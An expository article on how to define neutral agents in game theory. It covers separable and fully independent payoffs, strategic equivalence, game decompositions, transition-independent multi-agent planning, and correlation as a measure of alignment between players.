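# Neutral agents in game theory: payoff independence and why neutrality tends to break down

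## Games, payoffs and the words friendly, neutral and adversarial

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices made by two or more agents, such as people, firms, animals or computer programs, when how well each agent does can depend on what the others choose. It has precise models for agents whose interests coincide and for agents whose interests conflict completely. How to model two neutral agents is much less clear, although they seem common in ordinary life.

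Suppose Alice is backing up her photographs and Bob is downloading a film. They want different things, and neither cares whether the other succeeds, so most people would call them neutral toward each other. Expressing this in game theory requires specifying which feature of a model makes its agents neutral. The obvious candidates conflict, especially if Alice and Bob share an internet connection.

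### One game in one table

The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) describes a network with two users, here called Alice and Bob. TCP, the protocol that governs the traffic, requires each user's computer to slow down for a while when the network becomes congested. A defective implementation of TCP does not slow down. If both users run a correct implementation, each has an average delay of 1 millisecond. If both run a defective one, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one user runs a defective implementation, that user has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds.

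Turning this into a game requires a list of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is by that player's own goals. Alice and Bob both want short delays, so the payoff can be minus the delay. In the table below, Alice picks the row and Bob picks the column, without knowing each other's choice. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

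| | Bob: correct | Bob: defective |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: correct** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **Alice: defective** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

Alice's best response to an action of Bob's is the action that gives her the highest payoff against it. If Bob runs the correct version, she gets 0 by running the defective version and −1 by running the correct one. If Bob runs the defective version, she gets −3 by running the defective version and −4 by running the correct one. The defective version is therefore her dominant action, because it gives her a higher payoff whatever Bob does. By symmetry, it is Bob's dominant action too.

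A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so nobody gains by switching alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this table is the bottom right cell, where each player gets −3. Both would rather be in the top left cell, where each gets −1, but neither can get there alone. The game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, originally a story about two suspects deciding whether to confess.

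Alice and Bob wish each other no harm, yet each loses 3 milliseconds because of the other's choice. Bob's switch to the defective version lowers Alice's payoff by 3 whichever version she runs, from −1 to −4 or from 0 to −3, so it never changes which version is best for her. Payoffs that split in this way, into a part that depends on a player's own choice and a part that depends on the other's, are called separable. Whether Alice and Bob count as neutral depends on how neutral is defined.

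### What a payoff measures

Alice and Bob cared only about delay, so their payoffs were easy to write down. In general, a payoff covers everything a player cares about, which can include other people. As Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out, calling an agent "self-interested" in game theory means only that it has its own view of which states of the world are good and acts to bring them about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with two saints who are in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though neither is selfish. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta, the other the children of Bogotá, and an aid agency asks each of them to nominate a city. The agency gives most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Whatever the other does, each saint does best for her own children by naming her own city, so together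 they get the smallest donation.

If a player cares about another player's fortunes, that concern belongs in the payoffs from the start. Suppose Alice minded Bob's delay exactly as much as her own. Her payoff would then be minus the sum of the two delays: −2 if both run the correct version, −4 if only one does, and −6 if neither does. The correct version would now be her dominant action, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice's attitude therefore affects her payoffs, but it can't be inferred from the numbers alone, because a −4 could come from a slow backup or from resentment of Bob, and the analysis of the game is the same in both cases.

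Payoffs also differ from money and other resources. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare a sure 999,999 with an even chance of two million or nothing. If these are payoffs, the agent takes the gamble, because its average is a million and agents by definition maximise their average payoff. If they are sums of money, most people would take the sure amount, because the second million matters less to them than the first. A correct table of payoffs would have to reflect that difference.

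When players pick actions and no chance is involved, only the order of the payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, maps three bundles of goods first onto 3, 2 and 1 and then onto 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000, and the two lists represent the same preferences. When gambles are involved, the relative spacing matters too, but the zero point and the size of the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If *u* is a correct payoff function for an agent, then so is *au* + *b* for any positive constant *a* and any constant *b*.

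Each player's payoff scale can change separately, which affects the words used to describe conflict. Demski's *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* uses the example of matching pennies, in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, with Alice trying to match and Bob trying to differ. Here are four ways to write the game.

| Version | Payoffs if they match (Alice, Bob) | Payoffs if they differ (Alice, Bob) | Sums |
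|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Subtract ½ from everyone | ½, −½ | −½, ½ | 0 and 0 |
| Subtract 1 from Alice only | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Multiply Alice's original payoffs by 100 | 100, 0 | 0, 1 | 100 and 1 |

All four versions are the same game. Alice's best responses are the same in each version, and so are Bob's, because a player choosing an action compares only their own payoffs. The third version looks unfair to Alice, who can lose but not win, and in the fourth she seems to have far more at stake than Bob. Both impressions come from reading the numbers as amounts of something the players exchange. The payoffs in the fourth version also don't add up to a constant, so a literal test would reject it even though it is a textbook zero-sum game.

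The sum of two players' payoffs has no meaning without an assumption about how to compare them. Resources can be added directly. As *Positive sum doesn't mean "win-win"* (2026) points out, if one person gains 5 dollars and another loses 2, the total rises by 3, even though one of them is worse off, whereas the sign of a total of payoffs depends on how each player's payoffs are scaled. A definition of neutrality must therefore either be unaffected by rescaling one agent's payoffs or specify how to put both agents' payoffs on one scale.

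### The two clear poles

Common-payoff games are at one end. In these games, each combination of actions gives all players the same payoff. For example, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each must pick a side of the road. If both pick left or both pick right, each gets 1, and otherwise each gets 0. They have no conflict of interest, but they can still fail because there are two equilibria in which they pass safely, and the payoffs don't favour either one.

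The games at the other end are usually called zero-sum, though Demski prefers "completely adversarial". In these games, any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other. Hurting the opponent is therefore the same as helping oneself, so the opponent's best reply to any strategy is the one that gives the player that strategy's worst result. This justifies the cautious play associated with zero-sum games, in which each player picks the strategy whose worst result is least bad.

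Demski shows both extremes on a graph that plots each outcome of the game as a point, with Alice's payoff on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. If the players have the same preferences, the points lie on a rising line. If their preferences are completely opposed, the points lie on a falling line. Rescaling one player's payoffs can shift the line or change its steepness, but it cannot turn a rising line into a falling one or bend a straight line into a curve. The graph therefore still distinguishes the two cases after rescaling, unlike the sums in the table.

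The falling line must be straight, and theft shows why a curve that falls all the way is not enough. People often call theft zero-sum because it moves property without creating any, but Demski objects that a one-for-one transfer of resources is often far from zero-sum in payoffs. In an invented example, a thief finds two banknotes and can take none, one or both, while the owner is away and has no move to make. In banknotes, the outcomes for thief and owner are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), which always add up to two. If each of them values a first note much more than a second, so that holding none, one or two notes is worth 0, 7 or 10, the payoffs are (0, 10), (7, 7) and (10, 0).

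The thief and the owner rank these three outcomes in opposite order. But suppose the thief tosses a coin to decide between taking nothing and taking both notes. Each then has an average payoff of 5, and both would prefer the certain 7 that comes with one note apiece. Because they share this preference, the game is not completely adversarial. If the thief can break a window on the way in, they could also agree on leaving it intact, since breaking it would harm the owner and gain the thief nothing.

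A mixed strategy leaves the choice of action to chance, as the thief's coin does. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, prove that if two players' preferences are opposed over all mixed strategies as well as over plain actions, then their payoffs must satisfy *u*₂ = −*αu*₁ + *β* for some positive *α*. This is a falling straight line, and rescaling one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum. Game theorists had relied on the result since the 1950s, mostly without proof. They also note in a footnote that a game can be adversarial in its plain actions but stop being so once players may mix, as happens with the banknotes.

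"Zero-sum" can mean that the total amount of a resource is fixed or that agents' payoffs are opposed. These uses are easy to confuse, but the first doesn't prove the second. In the comments on the post, Demski favours saying "zero-sum in" some named thing. Politics, for example, may be zero-sum in seats or power, because the total is fixed, while its outcomes vary greatly in how good they are for everybody. Someone who hears only that politics is zero-sum may start reasoning as if every loss to the other side were a gain for their own.

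Complete opposition is also a relation between two players and does not extend well to larger groups. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a dummy player who cannot affect anyone and whose payoff brings the total to zero. Adding this player does not change the original players' relations with each other.

### Between the poles

In most games, the payoff pairs do not all lie on a single line when plotted on a graph. These are usually called mixed-motive games, and the network game is one. Alice and Bob both prefer (−1, −1) to (−3, −3), and the line through those two points rises. They disagree about which of the other two outcomes, (−4, 0) and (0, −4), is better, and the line through those points falls. The same pattern appears in any game where each player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst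 by cooperating alone.

A game theorist who commented on Demski's post imagines games on a scale from completely adversarial to completely cooperative, with mixed-motive games in the middle. The midpoint is not a good place to look for neutrality, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Each player's payoff depends heavily on what the other does, and each has a reason to act in a way that harms the other. The players have reasons both to cooperate and to work against each other, whereas neutral players would have neither.

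The picture of lines does not help either. A rising line rotated until it falls passes through a flat or vertical position, where, as Demski notes, one of the players has no preferences and finds all outcomes equally good. Alice and Bob each want something definite, but neither has any interest in the other's success.

If the two instead have separate connections, each one's delay is 1 or 2 milliseconds depending only on their own software. The four outcomes, plotted as pairs of delays, form the corners of a square rather than lying on a line. If "mixed-motive" means only that preferences are neither identical nor opposed, this game is therefore mixed-motive, like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The standard three-way division has no separate category for the pair that looks most neutral.

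An agent can also be bad for someone without responding to what she does. In an example from Shoham and Leyton-Brown, a woman is deciding whether to go to a club, go to a film or stay at home. The club is worth 100 to her on her own, but her nemesis is there 60% of the time and his company lowers that by 90. A friend who improves any evening by half is there 25% of the time. Her expected payoffs are 51.75 for the club, 50 for home and 46.75 for the film, so she goes to the club. The nemesis makes the club worse for her, but his odds of being there are the same whatever she does. Shoham and Leyton-Brown then ask what would change if he hated her and tried to avoid her, while the friend was indifferent to seeing her. The problem then becomes one for game theory.

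"Hostile", "friendly" and "indifferent" describe attitudes, which a payoff table does not record. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, call "indifferent" and "friendly" troublesome to capture in standard game-theoretic language. "Neutral" might describe payoffs, the relation between two agents' goals, or an agent's behaviour. Payoffs could be called neutral if one agent's actions don't affect how well the other does, or at least don't affect which action is best for the other. Goals could be called neutral if neither agent gives any weight to the other's success, or if knowing how one ranks the outcomes tells you nothing about how the other ranks them. An agent's behaviour could be called neutral if it stays the same whatever strategy the other agent adopts.

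## Neutral as having separate payoffs

The most exact definition of neutral agents is based on the structure of their payoffs. On this view, Alice and Bob are neutral if neither one's choice affects the other's decision, whatever they feel about each other. Anyone with the payoff table can check this by subtraction, and rescaling one agent's payoffs doesn't change the answer. The definition also gives neutral pairs a definite, perhaps unexpected, place in relation to common interest and complete opposition.

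### Two definitions and a test

Write *u*ᵢ for an agent's payoff, *a*ᵢ for its own action and *a*ⱼ for the other agent's action. Payoffs are fully independent if, for both agents,

*u*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ)

so that each agent's payoff depends on its own action only. Alice and Bob have payoffs like this when they use separate internet connections. The network game has separable payoffs, which means that, for both agents,

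*u*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) + *g*ᵢ(*a*ⱼ)

Payoffs are fully independent in the special case where *g* never varies. In the network game, Alice's *f* is −1 if she runs the correct version and 0 if she runs the defective one. Her *g* is 0 if Bob runs the correct version and −3 if he runs the defective one. Her payoff in each of the four outcomes is the sum of *f* and *g*.

Separability can be checked from the payoff table without finding *f* and *g*. In a two-by-two table, Alice's payoffs are separable if her gain from switching rows is the same in both columns. In the network game, switching to the defective version gains her 1 in both columns. Bob's payoffs are separable if his gain from switching columns is the same in both rows. In a larger table, the test must hold for every pair of rows and every pair of columns. Full independence is a stronger condition, which requires Alice's payoff to be constant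 along each row and Bob's to be constant down each column.

The two drivers choosing a side of the road fail the test. Switching from left to right lowers a driver's payoff by 1 if the other driver is on the left and raises it by 1 if the other is on the right. Matching pennies fails in the same way.

Having a dominant action does not make a player neutral in this sense. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player might get 5 for defecting alone, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. Defecting is always better for Alice, but it gains her 2 if Bob cooperates and only 1 if he defects. If defecting also took effort that lowered her payoff by 1.5, she would defect if Bob cooperated and cooperate if he defected. In the network game, a similar reduction in payoff would affect her decision in the same way whatever Bob did.

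Multiplying all of Alice's payoffs by a positive number scales both of her gains equally, and adding a constant changes neither, so equal gains stay equal. But the test depends on the spacing of the payoffs. Alice's payoffs in the network game, from worst to best, are −4, −3, −1 and 0. Replacing them with 1, 2, 3 and 5 keeps their order, but her gain from switching is now 2 in one column and 1 in the other. Separability therefore requires an agent to have preferences over gambles, not just a ranking of outcomes.

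### Where common interest and conflict overlap

Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call two games strategically equivalent if every player's gain from switching actions, with the others' actions held fixed, is the same in both. Each player's payoffs in two such games can differ only by amounts that the player's own action doesn't affect. If Alice received a bonus of 10 whenever Bob ran the defective version, she would be better off but have no reason to choose differently. Best responses depend only on gains from switching, so strategically equivalent games have the same Nash equilibria. Deleting *g* from any separable game leaves a fully independent game that is strategically equivalent to it.

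Strategic equivalence defines a larger family of games around each pole. One family, the potential games, contains every game that is strategically equivalent to a common-payoff game. The other contains every game that is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. The two families overlap, and for two players the overlap consists of exactly the separable games.

The proof is short. Pick any two of Alice's actions and any two of Bob's, which gives a block of four cells. For each player, compute the cross-difference

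*D* = top left − bottom left − top right + bottom right

which is zero exactly when the player passes the test. Adding an amount to Alice's payoffs that depends only on Bob's action doesn't change her *D*, because the amount for each column enters once with a plus and once with a minus. The same is true for Bob with the rows. Strategically equivalent games therefore have the same cross-differences.

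In a common-payoff game, Alice and Bob have the same payoffs, so *D*(Alice) = *D*(Bob). In a zero-sum game, their payoffs are opposite, so *D*(Alice) = −*D*(Bob). If a game is strategically equivalent to both a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game, both equations hold, so *D*(Alice) and *D*(Bob) must be zero. Every block therefore passes the test for both players.

To recover the separable form, choose a reference action *a*\* for Alice and *b*\* for Bob. Because all the cross-differences are zero, Alice's payoff satisfies

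*u*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*, *b*\*) + [*u*(*a*\*, *b*) − *u*(*a*\*, *b*\*)]

The term before the bracket depends only on her action and the bracket depends only on Bob's.

The converse also holds. If payoffs are separable, giving both players *f*(Alice) + *f*(Bob) produces a common-payoff game with the same gains from switching. Giving Alice *f*(Alice) − *f*(Bob) and Bob the negative of that produces a zero-sum game. The results for the network game are below, with Alice's action and payoff first.

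| Actions | Network game | Common-payoff version | Zero-sum version |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, correct | −1, −1 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| correct, defective | −4, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| defective, correct | 0, −4 | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| defective, defective | −3, −3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In all three games, each player gains exactly 1 by switching to the defective version, whatever the other does. Someone who knew only these gains could not tell whether Alice and Bob were partners, rivals or neither.

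This result depends on strategic equivalence. A game that is literally both common-payoff and zero-sum gives both agents 0 in every cell, so neither cares about anything. Allowing for strategic equivalence lets the result also cover agents who care a great deal about their own choices.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet also show that two-player games in the overlap generically have a strictly dominant equilibrium, in which each player picks the action with the highest *f*. "Generically" excludes ties, because if two actions share the highest *f*, a player can mix them in any proportion and the game has infinitely many equilibria. Without ties, Alice doesn't need to predict Bob's choice, hide her own or move before he does. The players don't face the problem that separates game theory from individual decision-making, and this is the best reason to call such a pair neutral.

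The definition's strictness depends on which notion of equivalence it uses. Some game theorists use a looser notion that requires only that equivalent games have the same best responses. Under that notion, the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 would also be in the overlap, because each player has a dominant action. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prefer the stricter notion because it fits the way games can be added together. They list the Prisoner's Dilemma as a game in the overlap, but only some versions meet their own condition, namely those in which a player gains the same amount by defecting against a cooperator as against a defector.

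### Splitting a game into parts

The overlap is part of a more general result. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that any two-player game with finitely many actions splits in exactly one way into a separable part, a common-interest part and a conflict part. In the common-interest and conflict parts, each player's payoffs add up to zero across that player's own actions, whatever the other player does, which keeps anything separable out of those two parts.

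In an invented example, Alice and Bob each choose between a café in the north of town and one in the south. Alice gets 4 if they end up in the same café and 0 otherwise. Bob gets 2 in the northern café and 0 in the southern one, whether or not Alice is there.

We first subtract from each of Alice's payoffs her average payoff against the same choice by Bob. The average is 2 in both columns, so this leaves +2 when they are together and −2 when they are apart. We then subtract the average of each of her rows, which is already 0. The remainder is the interaction in her payoffs. The same steps reduce Bob's payoffs to 0 everywhere, because his payoff depends only on his own choice.

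The common-interest part is half the sum of the two players' remaining payoffs, which gives each player +1 together and −1 apart. The conflict part is half the difference, which gives Alice +1 together and −1 apart, and gives Bob the reverse. Adding the two parts gives back Alice's +2 and −2 and Bob's zeros.

Bob is completely indifferent to Alice, yet the game contains equal amounts of common interest and conflict. This places it halfway between the poles, but Alice and Bob aren't a neutral pair in the structural sense, because Alice's best choice depends entirely on Bob's. In a separable game, the amounts of common interest and conflict are both zero. The balance between them is the same in both games, so recording only that balance would not distinguish the two.

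The measured amounts of conflict and common interest need some caution because they can change even when the players' incentives don't. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) gives an earlier decomposition that also isolates a conflict part, which it calls harmonic. *Decomposition of Games* (Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a version of matching pennies where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, a game of pure conflict. Doubling one player's payoffs doesn't change how either player should act, but it raised the conflict part to 3/2 and introduced a common-interest part of 1/2. Listing one player's "tails" twice, as though it were two different actions, also changed the decomposition.

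A related problem arises when the players have different numbers of actions. *A Note On Orthogonal Decomposition of Finite Games* (Li, Cheng and He, 2019) shows that the split into zero-sum and common-interest games then depends on the mathematical rule for deciding when two games count as unrelated.

Doubling a player's payoffs or listing an action twice doesn't change whether a two-player game is separable. If a player's cross-differences are all zero, they remain zero after doubling, and a repeated action only adds more cross-differences that are zero. These changes can therefore alter how much of an interaction counts as conflict, but not whether the two agents interact strategically at all.

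### Three or more players

With three players, the overlap between the two families also contains games that are not separable. Hwang and Rey-Bellet's example is the linear Cournot model, in which several firms sell the same product and its price falls by a fixed amount for each extra unit of total output.

Suppose three firms have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If the other two firms produce 4 units between them, the remaining firm earns most by producing 4 units. If they produce 6, its best output is 3. No quantity is best regardless of what the others do, so the payoffs fail the test. Yet the game is strategically equivalent to both a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game.

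This is possible because a third player's payoff can match or offset the losses the other two cause each other. Call the outputs *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. Firms 1 and 2 each lose *s*₁*s*₂ in revenue because of the other's output. Firm 3 can't control *s*₁*s*₂, so adding any multiple of it to firm 3's payoff doesn't change firm 3's incentives. If firm 3 also loses *s*₁*s*₂, all three firms have the same payoff from this term. If firm 3 gains 2*s*₁*s*₂ instead, the three payoffs from it add up to zero. The same method works for the other two pairs of firms.

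A bystander who has no influence on the traffic can do the same for the two drivers. Giving the bystander the same payoff as the drivers makes the game common-payoff, and giving the bystander minus twice that payoff makes it zero-sum. The game is now in the overlap, but the drivers depend on each other just as much as before. The dummy player who can turn any game into a zero-sum game works in the same way.

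The overlap between common interest and conflict therefore identifies neutrality only for pairs. For larger groups, we have to check directly that each agent's gain from switching actions is the same whatever all the others do. If it is, and there are no ties, each agent still has a dominant action.

### Gifts and harms

The main objection to this account is that agents with separable payoffs can still greatly help or harm each other. In the donation form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other 3.

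| | Bob: give | Bob: keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: give** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Alice: keep** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Alice gains 1 by keeping in either column, and Bob gains 1 by keeping in either row, so the payoffs are separable. But Alice's choice changes her payoff by 1, while Bob's choice changes it by 3. Both players keep and get 0, although each would get 2 if both gave. The payoffs would still be separable if the gift were worth 3,000 instead of 3, yet it would be strange to say that the players have nothing to do with each other.

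The donation game is also the same game as the network game, described differently. Subtracting 3 from every payoff in the table above gives the table for Alice and Bob's software, with "give" in place of "correct" and "keep" in place of "defective". This doesn't change the game, because the zero point of a payoff scale is arbitrary. Bob withholds a gift in one description and slows down Alice's connection in the other. Many people would consider it neutral to withhold a gift from a stranger, but wouldn't say the same about slowing down a stranger's connection. That distinction requires a baseline for how well off Alice would be if Bob left her alone, which the payoff table doesn't contain.

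Strategically equivalent games can differ in the part of the payoffs that matters here. Candogan and colleagues show that the part of a player's payoff that doesn't depend on the player's own action has no effect on the equilibria but is fundamental to how good they are. By changing that part alone, they can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning the outcomes that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. In the common-payoff version of the network game, for example, the players get the best outcome when both run the defective version, whereas in the original game both would prefer to be running the correct one. One would therefore give the pair opposite advice in the two games, even though each player's incentives are the same.

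Economists have long treated separable effects as a kind of externality, an effect on someone else that the person causing it has no reason to consider. Montgomery (1976), in *Separability and vanishing externalities*, discusses Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston's influential argument about two firms whose activities affect each other. They held that taxes and private bargaining are likely to lead the firms to the best result only if the externalities are separable, meaning that one firm's activity doesn't change what it costs the other to produce one more unit. This is the same idea as the 2×2 test, applied to quantities instead of a pair of actions.

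The network game suggests why separability would help. Bob's defective software reduces Alice's payoff by 3 whichever version she runs, so charging him 3 for running it is correct in either case. Because he gains only 1 from the software, he would then stop using it. If the harm varied with Alice's choice, the right charge would vary too. Montgomery thinks that even Davis and Whinston were too optimistic, and argues that the assumptions needed to make taxes and bargaining work properly rule out externalities in any observable situation. Throughout this debate, though, separability is a condition for correcting harm and does not imply that there is no harm.

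A defender of the structural definition can reply that "neutral" was meant to describe decisions, and that harm is a separate question. This works as long as the table lists everything the agents can do. Suppose the players in the donation game can also make agreements. Bob's gift raises Alice's payoff by 3 and lowers his own by 1, so she has a reason to offer him something for it, or to make her own gift conditional on his. Once she can do that, Bob's choices affect which of her options is best, and the larger game is no longer separable. Two agents with fully independent payoffs can't help or harm each other, so they have nothing to offer or threaten.

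### Goals that are separate and situations that are not

So far each agent has made one choice. When agents act repeatedly, one can affect another by changing what the other wants to happen or the circumstances in which it has to act. Researchers who study planning for teams of machines have separate terms for these two effects. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. In a decentralised version, several agents do this at once, and each may see only part of the situation.

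*Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) divides the state of the world into a local state for each agent and external features, such as the weather or the time of day, that no agent can influence. A problem is transition independent if each agent's next local state depends only on its own local state, its own action and the external features. It is reward independent if the team's total reward combines local rewards, each of which depends on one agent's local state and action, in such a way that maximising each local reward also maximises the total, as with a simple sum. The paper's agents share this total reward. For agents with their own goals, the natural counterpart is that each agent's reward depends only on its own local state and action.

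Their main example is a pair of rovers exploring neighbouring areas of Mars. One rover's movements don't affect where the other is or what it has collected, so the problem is transition independent. But some sites lie on the border between the two areas. If both rovers run the same experiment there, the second result adds little. If they photograph the site from different positions, the pictures may be worth more together than separately, because scientists can use them to build a three-dimensional model. The value of one rover's work depends on what the other does, even though neither can interfere with the other. *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (2014) also allows rewards to depend on combinations of states that the agents reach at different times.

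The opposite combination matters more for neutrality. Suppose one rover collects rocks and another takes weather readings, and each is rewarded only for its own work. The weather rover can take a reading worth 6 on the plain, or try for a reading worth 10 on a ridge beyond a narrow pass. If the pass is clear, the weather rover gets through with probability 0.9, so trying for the ridge is worth 9 on average. If the rock rover is working in the pass, the probability falls to 0.4 and the average to 4.

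Neither rover has a stake in the other's task, and their rewards are independent in the sense just described. But if we treat each rover's whole plan as a single action in a payoff table, the payoffs are not separable. For the weather rover, trying for the ridge instead of staying on the plain gains 3 when the pass is clear and loses 2 when it isn't. The rock rover changes the weather rover's best plan just by going where the rocks are. Separate goals therefore don't guarantee separable payoffs, let alone fully independent ones.

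If rewards and transitions are both independent, each agent's total reward depends only on its own plan and on chance. Becker and colleagues add the conditions that each agent fully observes its own local state and that its observations do not depend on the other agents. The team's problem then breaks up into one ordinary planning problem per agent. These separate problems take only polynomial time to solve, whereas the time needed for the general decentralised problem can grow faster than any polynomial in its size, even with two agents. If any one of the independence conditions fails, the problem no longer breaks up this way.

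Agents with independent transitions can still have correlated results. Two rovers in the same dust storm may both do badly, although neither has affected the other.

Transition independence can also hold approximately. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) calls a problem δ-transition dependent if the other agents change any one agent's transition probabilities by at most δ. Even when δ is small, the effect on payoffs can be large. Changing the chance of an outcome worth 1,000 by one percentage point changes the expected payoff by 10, which is as much as the reading on the ridge is worth.

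Where an interaction appears also depends on modeling choices. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) describes robots moving through a shared space, each with a state that changes independently of the others. The robots' rewards can include penalties for congestion and collisions. A collision in such a model lowers a robot's reward but can't knock another robot off course, because then one robot's state changes would depend on another robot.

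Becker and colleagues make a similar simplification for drones on a reconnaissance mission. Each square of their map represents a mile of airspace, which leaves room for many drones to cross it at once without interfering. If the squares were only a few metres wide, two drones could need the same square at the same time, and their transitions would no longer be independent.

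## Neutral as the zero point between hostile and friendly

The test for separable payoffs has a yes-or-no result. But people can be hostile or friendly to different degrees, and in ordinary speech a neutral person is at the point between the two. To make this exact, one would assign a pair of agents a number that is negative if they are hostile, positive if they are friendly, and zero if they are neutral. Researchers have tried to construct such a number from the agents' goals and from how one agent's behaviour responds to the other's.

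### Turner's question

In 2021 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, asked how to measure the alignment of two players, meaning roughly how far one player's interests or actions serve the other's. He put common-payoff games at one end of the scale and constant-sum games, where the payoffs always add up to the same total, at the other. He had no rule for the games in between, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and said the question might be badly posed.

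Someone who answered him suggested fixing a third point. On a scale from −1 to 1, complete disinterest should get 0, as in this game:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice: bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Alice gets 1 for playing top and Bob gets 1 for playing right, whatever the other does, so their payoffs are fully independent. The person who gave this example also proposed a much broader rule, by which Bob is disinterested if no change to Alice's payoffs would change what he does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is Bob's dominant action, so he defects whatever Alice's payoffs are. He would therefore count as disinterested, even though his choice makes her payoff much lower.

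### Correlation between payoffs

Turner and his collaborator Jacob Stavrianos considered covariance, a standard statistical measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. For each outcome of the game, the difference between Alice's payoff and her average is multiplied by the difference between Bob's payoff and his, and the covariance is the average of these products. Dividing it by both players' standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Unlike covariance, correlation stays the same if we multiply one player's payoffs by a positive number. It is 1 when the payoff pairs lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one, so it gives the right values at the friendly and hostile extremes.

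The covariance is also zero, as expected, when payoffs are fully independent. Suppose Alice and Bob have separate connections with delays of 1 or 2 milliseconds, and all four outcomes are equally likely. Alice is always half a millisecond above or below her average, and so is Bob. Multiplying their deviations gives ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼ for the four outcomes, which average zero. The covariance is zero for any other probabilities too, as long as the two choose independently.

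The donation game, in which each player can give up 1 to give the other 3, is harder to classify. If every outcome is equally likely, each player's average payoff is 1. The payoffs differ from that average by (1, 1) if both give, (−2, 2) or (2, −2) if only one gives, and (−1, −1) if neither does. The products are 1, −4, −4 and 1, so the covariance is −1.5. Each player's variance is 2.5, so the correlation is −1.5/2.5 = −0.6. On this scale the players are more than halfway to complete opposition, although both are better off if both give than if neither does.

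If a gift lowers the giver's payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, the correlation is −2*bc*/(*b*² + *c*²). With *c* = 1, the correlation is −1 when *b* = 1 (a plain transfer), −0.6 when *b* = 3, and about −0.0007 when *b* = 3,000. Oddly, the players look more neutral as they become able to do more for each other. This happens because Alice's payoff comes to depend almost entirely on Bob's choice and Bob's almost entirely on hers, and the two choices are independent.

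Correlation also varies among games that give the players the same incentives. The donation game is the network game under another description, so the network game has a correlation of −0.6 as well. Here it is beside three games that are strategically equivalent to it:

| Game | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Zero-sum version | −1 |
| Network game | −0.6 |
| Network game without the effect of the other's choice | 0 |
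| Common-payoff version | 1 |

The differences come entirely from the part of each player's payoff that the other controls, which strategic equivalence ignores. Counting this part could be a merit of correlation, since it determines whether the players harm each other. But it also means that a definition of neutrality based on correlation has little to do with how the players should choose.

### Uncorrelated payoffs can still depend on both players

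Fully independent payoffs always have zero correlation, but payoffs with zero correlation are not always independent. For example, suppose Alice gets 1 if both players choose their first action or both choose their second, and −1 otherwise. Bob gets 1 if Alice chooses her first action and −1 if she chooses her second.

| | Bob: first | Bob: second |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: first** | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |
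| **Alice: second** | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |

Both averages are zero, and the products of the payoffs are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the correlation is 0. But Bob's payoff depends only on Alice's action, and her best action depends on his. He therefore has reason to pay her, threaten her or mislead her about his own choice, so few people would call this pair neutral.

A more refined statistic would not distinguish this game from one with fully independent payoffs of 1 and −1, because both games produce the same four payoff pairs. Under uniform play, Alice's payoff carries no information about Bob's in either game. The games differ only in who controls which payoff, and a list of payoff pairs doesn't show that.

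Agents with uncorrelated goals, whose rankings of the outcomes tell us nothing about each other, can still care about the same outcomes. *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games* studies large games with random payoffs, where a single parameter sets the correlation between the two players' payoffs in each cell. As the parameter rises, the games shift gradually from zero-sum to identical payoffs, and at 0 the payoffs are uncorrelated. Even then, Alice's gain from switching rows differs from column to column, because her payoff in each cell is drawn separately. The draws come from a normal distribution, so the chance of a separable game, where neither player's gain from switching depends on the other's choice, is zero. Agents with uncorrelated goals also have many ways to affect each other in experiments that put them in a shared gridworld, a small simulated maze.

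### Turner's objections to correlation

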